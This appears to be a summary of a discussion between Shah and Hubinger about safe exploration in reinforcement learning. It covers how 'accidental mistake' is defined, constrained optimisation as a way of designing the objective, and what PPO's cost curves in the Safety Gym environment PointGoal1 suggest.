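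Shah answered that he had been reporting how the field uses the term and didn't want safety researchers to give it a second meaning. He agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful AI systems but thought it worked well for current ones, such as a self-driving car that engineers want to train without any collisions, because the engineers can judge from outside what counts as a mistake. Hubinger corrected his description of Shah's position but remained sceptical that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept.

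Shah and Hubinger largely agreed about the constraints, which both considered part of the training objective. Hubinger concluded that constrained optimisation is more a way of designing the objective than a technique for safe exploration, although it also affects exploration when it limits what the agent tries during training. A commenter who had worked on Safety Gym put less weight on the categories. He expected the boundaries between episodes to matter less over time, and a smooth range between wanted and unwanted behaviour. For example, a robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but people would also like it to avoid movements that cause extra wear.

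Hubinger and Shah both view an unconstrained agent as one trained on an objective with a part missing. The training results support this explanation of the agent's harm. If exploration were the main cause, cost should fall as the agent learns, but PPO's cost in PointGoal1 hardly changed after the first million steps. Exploration could still cause some of the cost late in training, because PPO keeps choosing its actions partly at random. Rerunning the trained agents with the most likely action at every step would show how much of the cost comes from this randomness.
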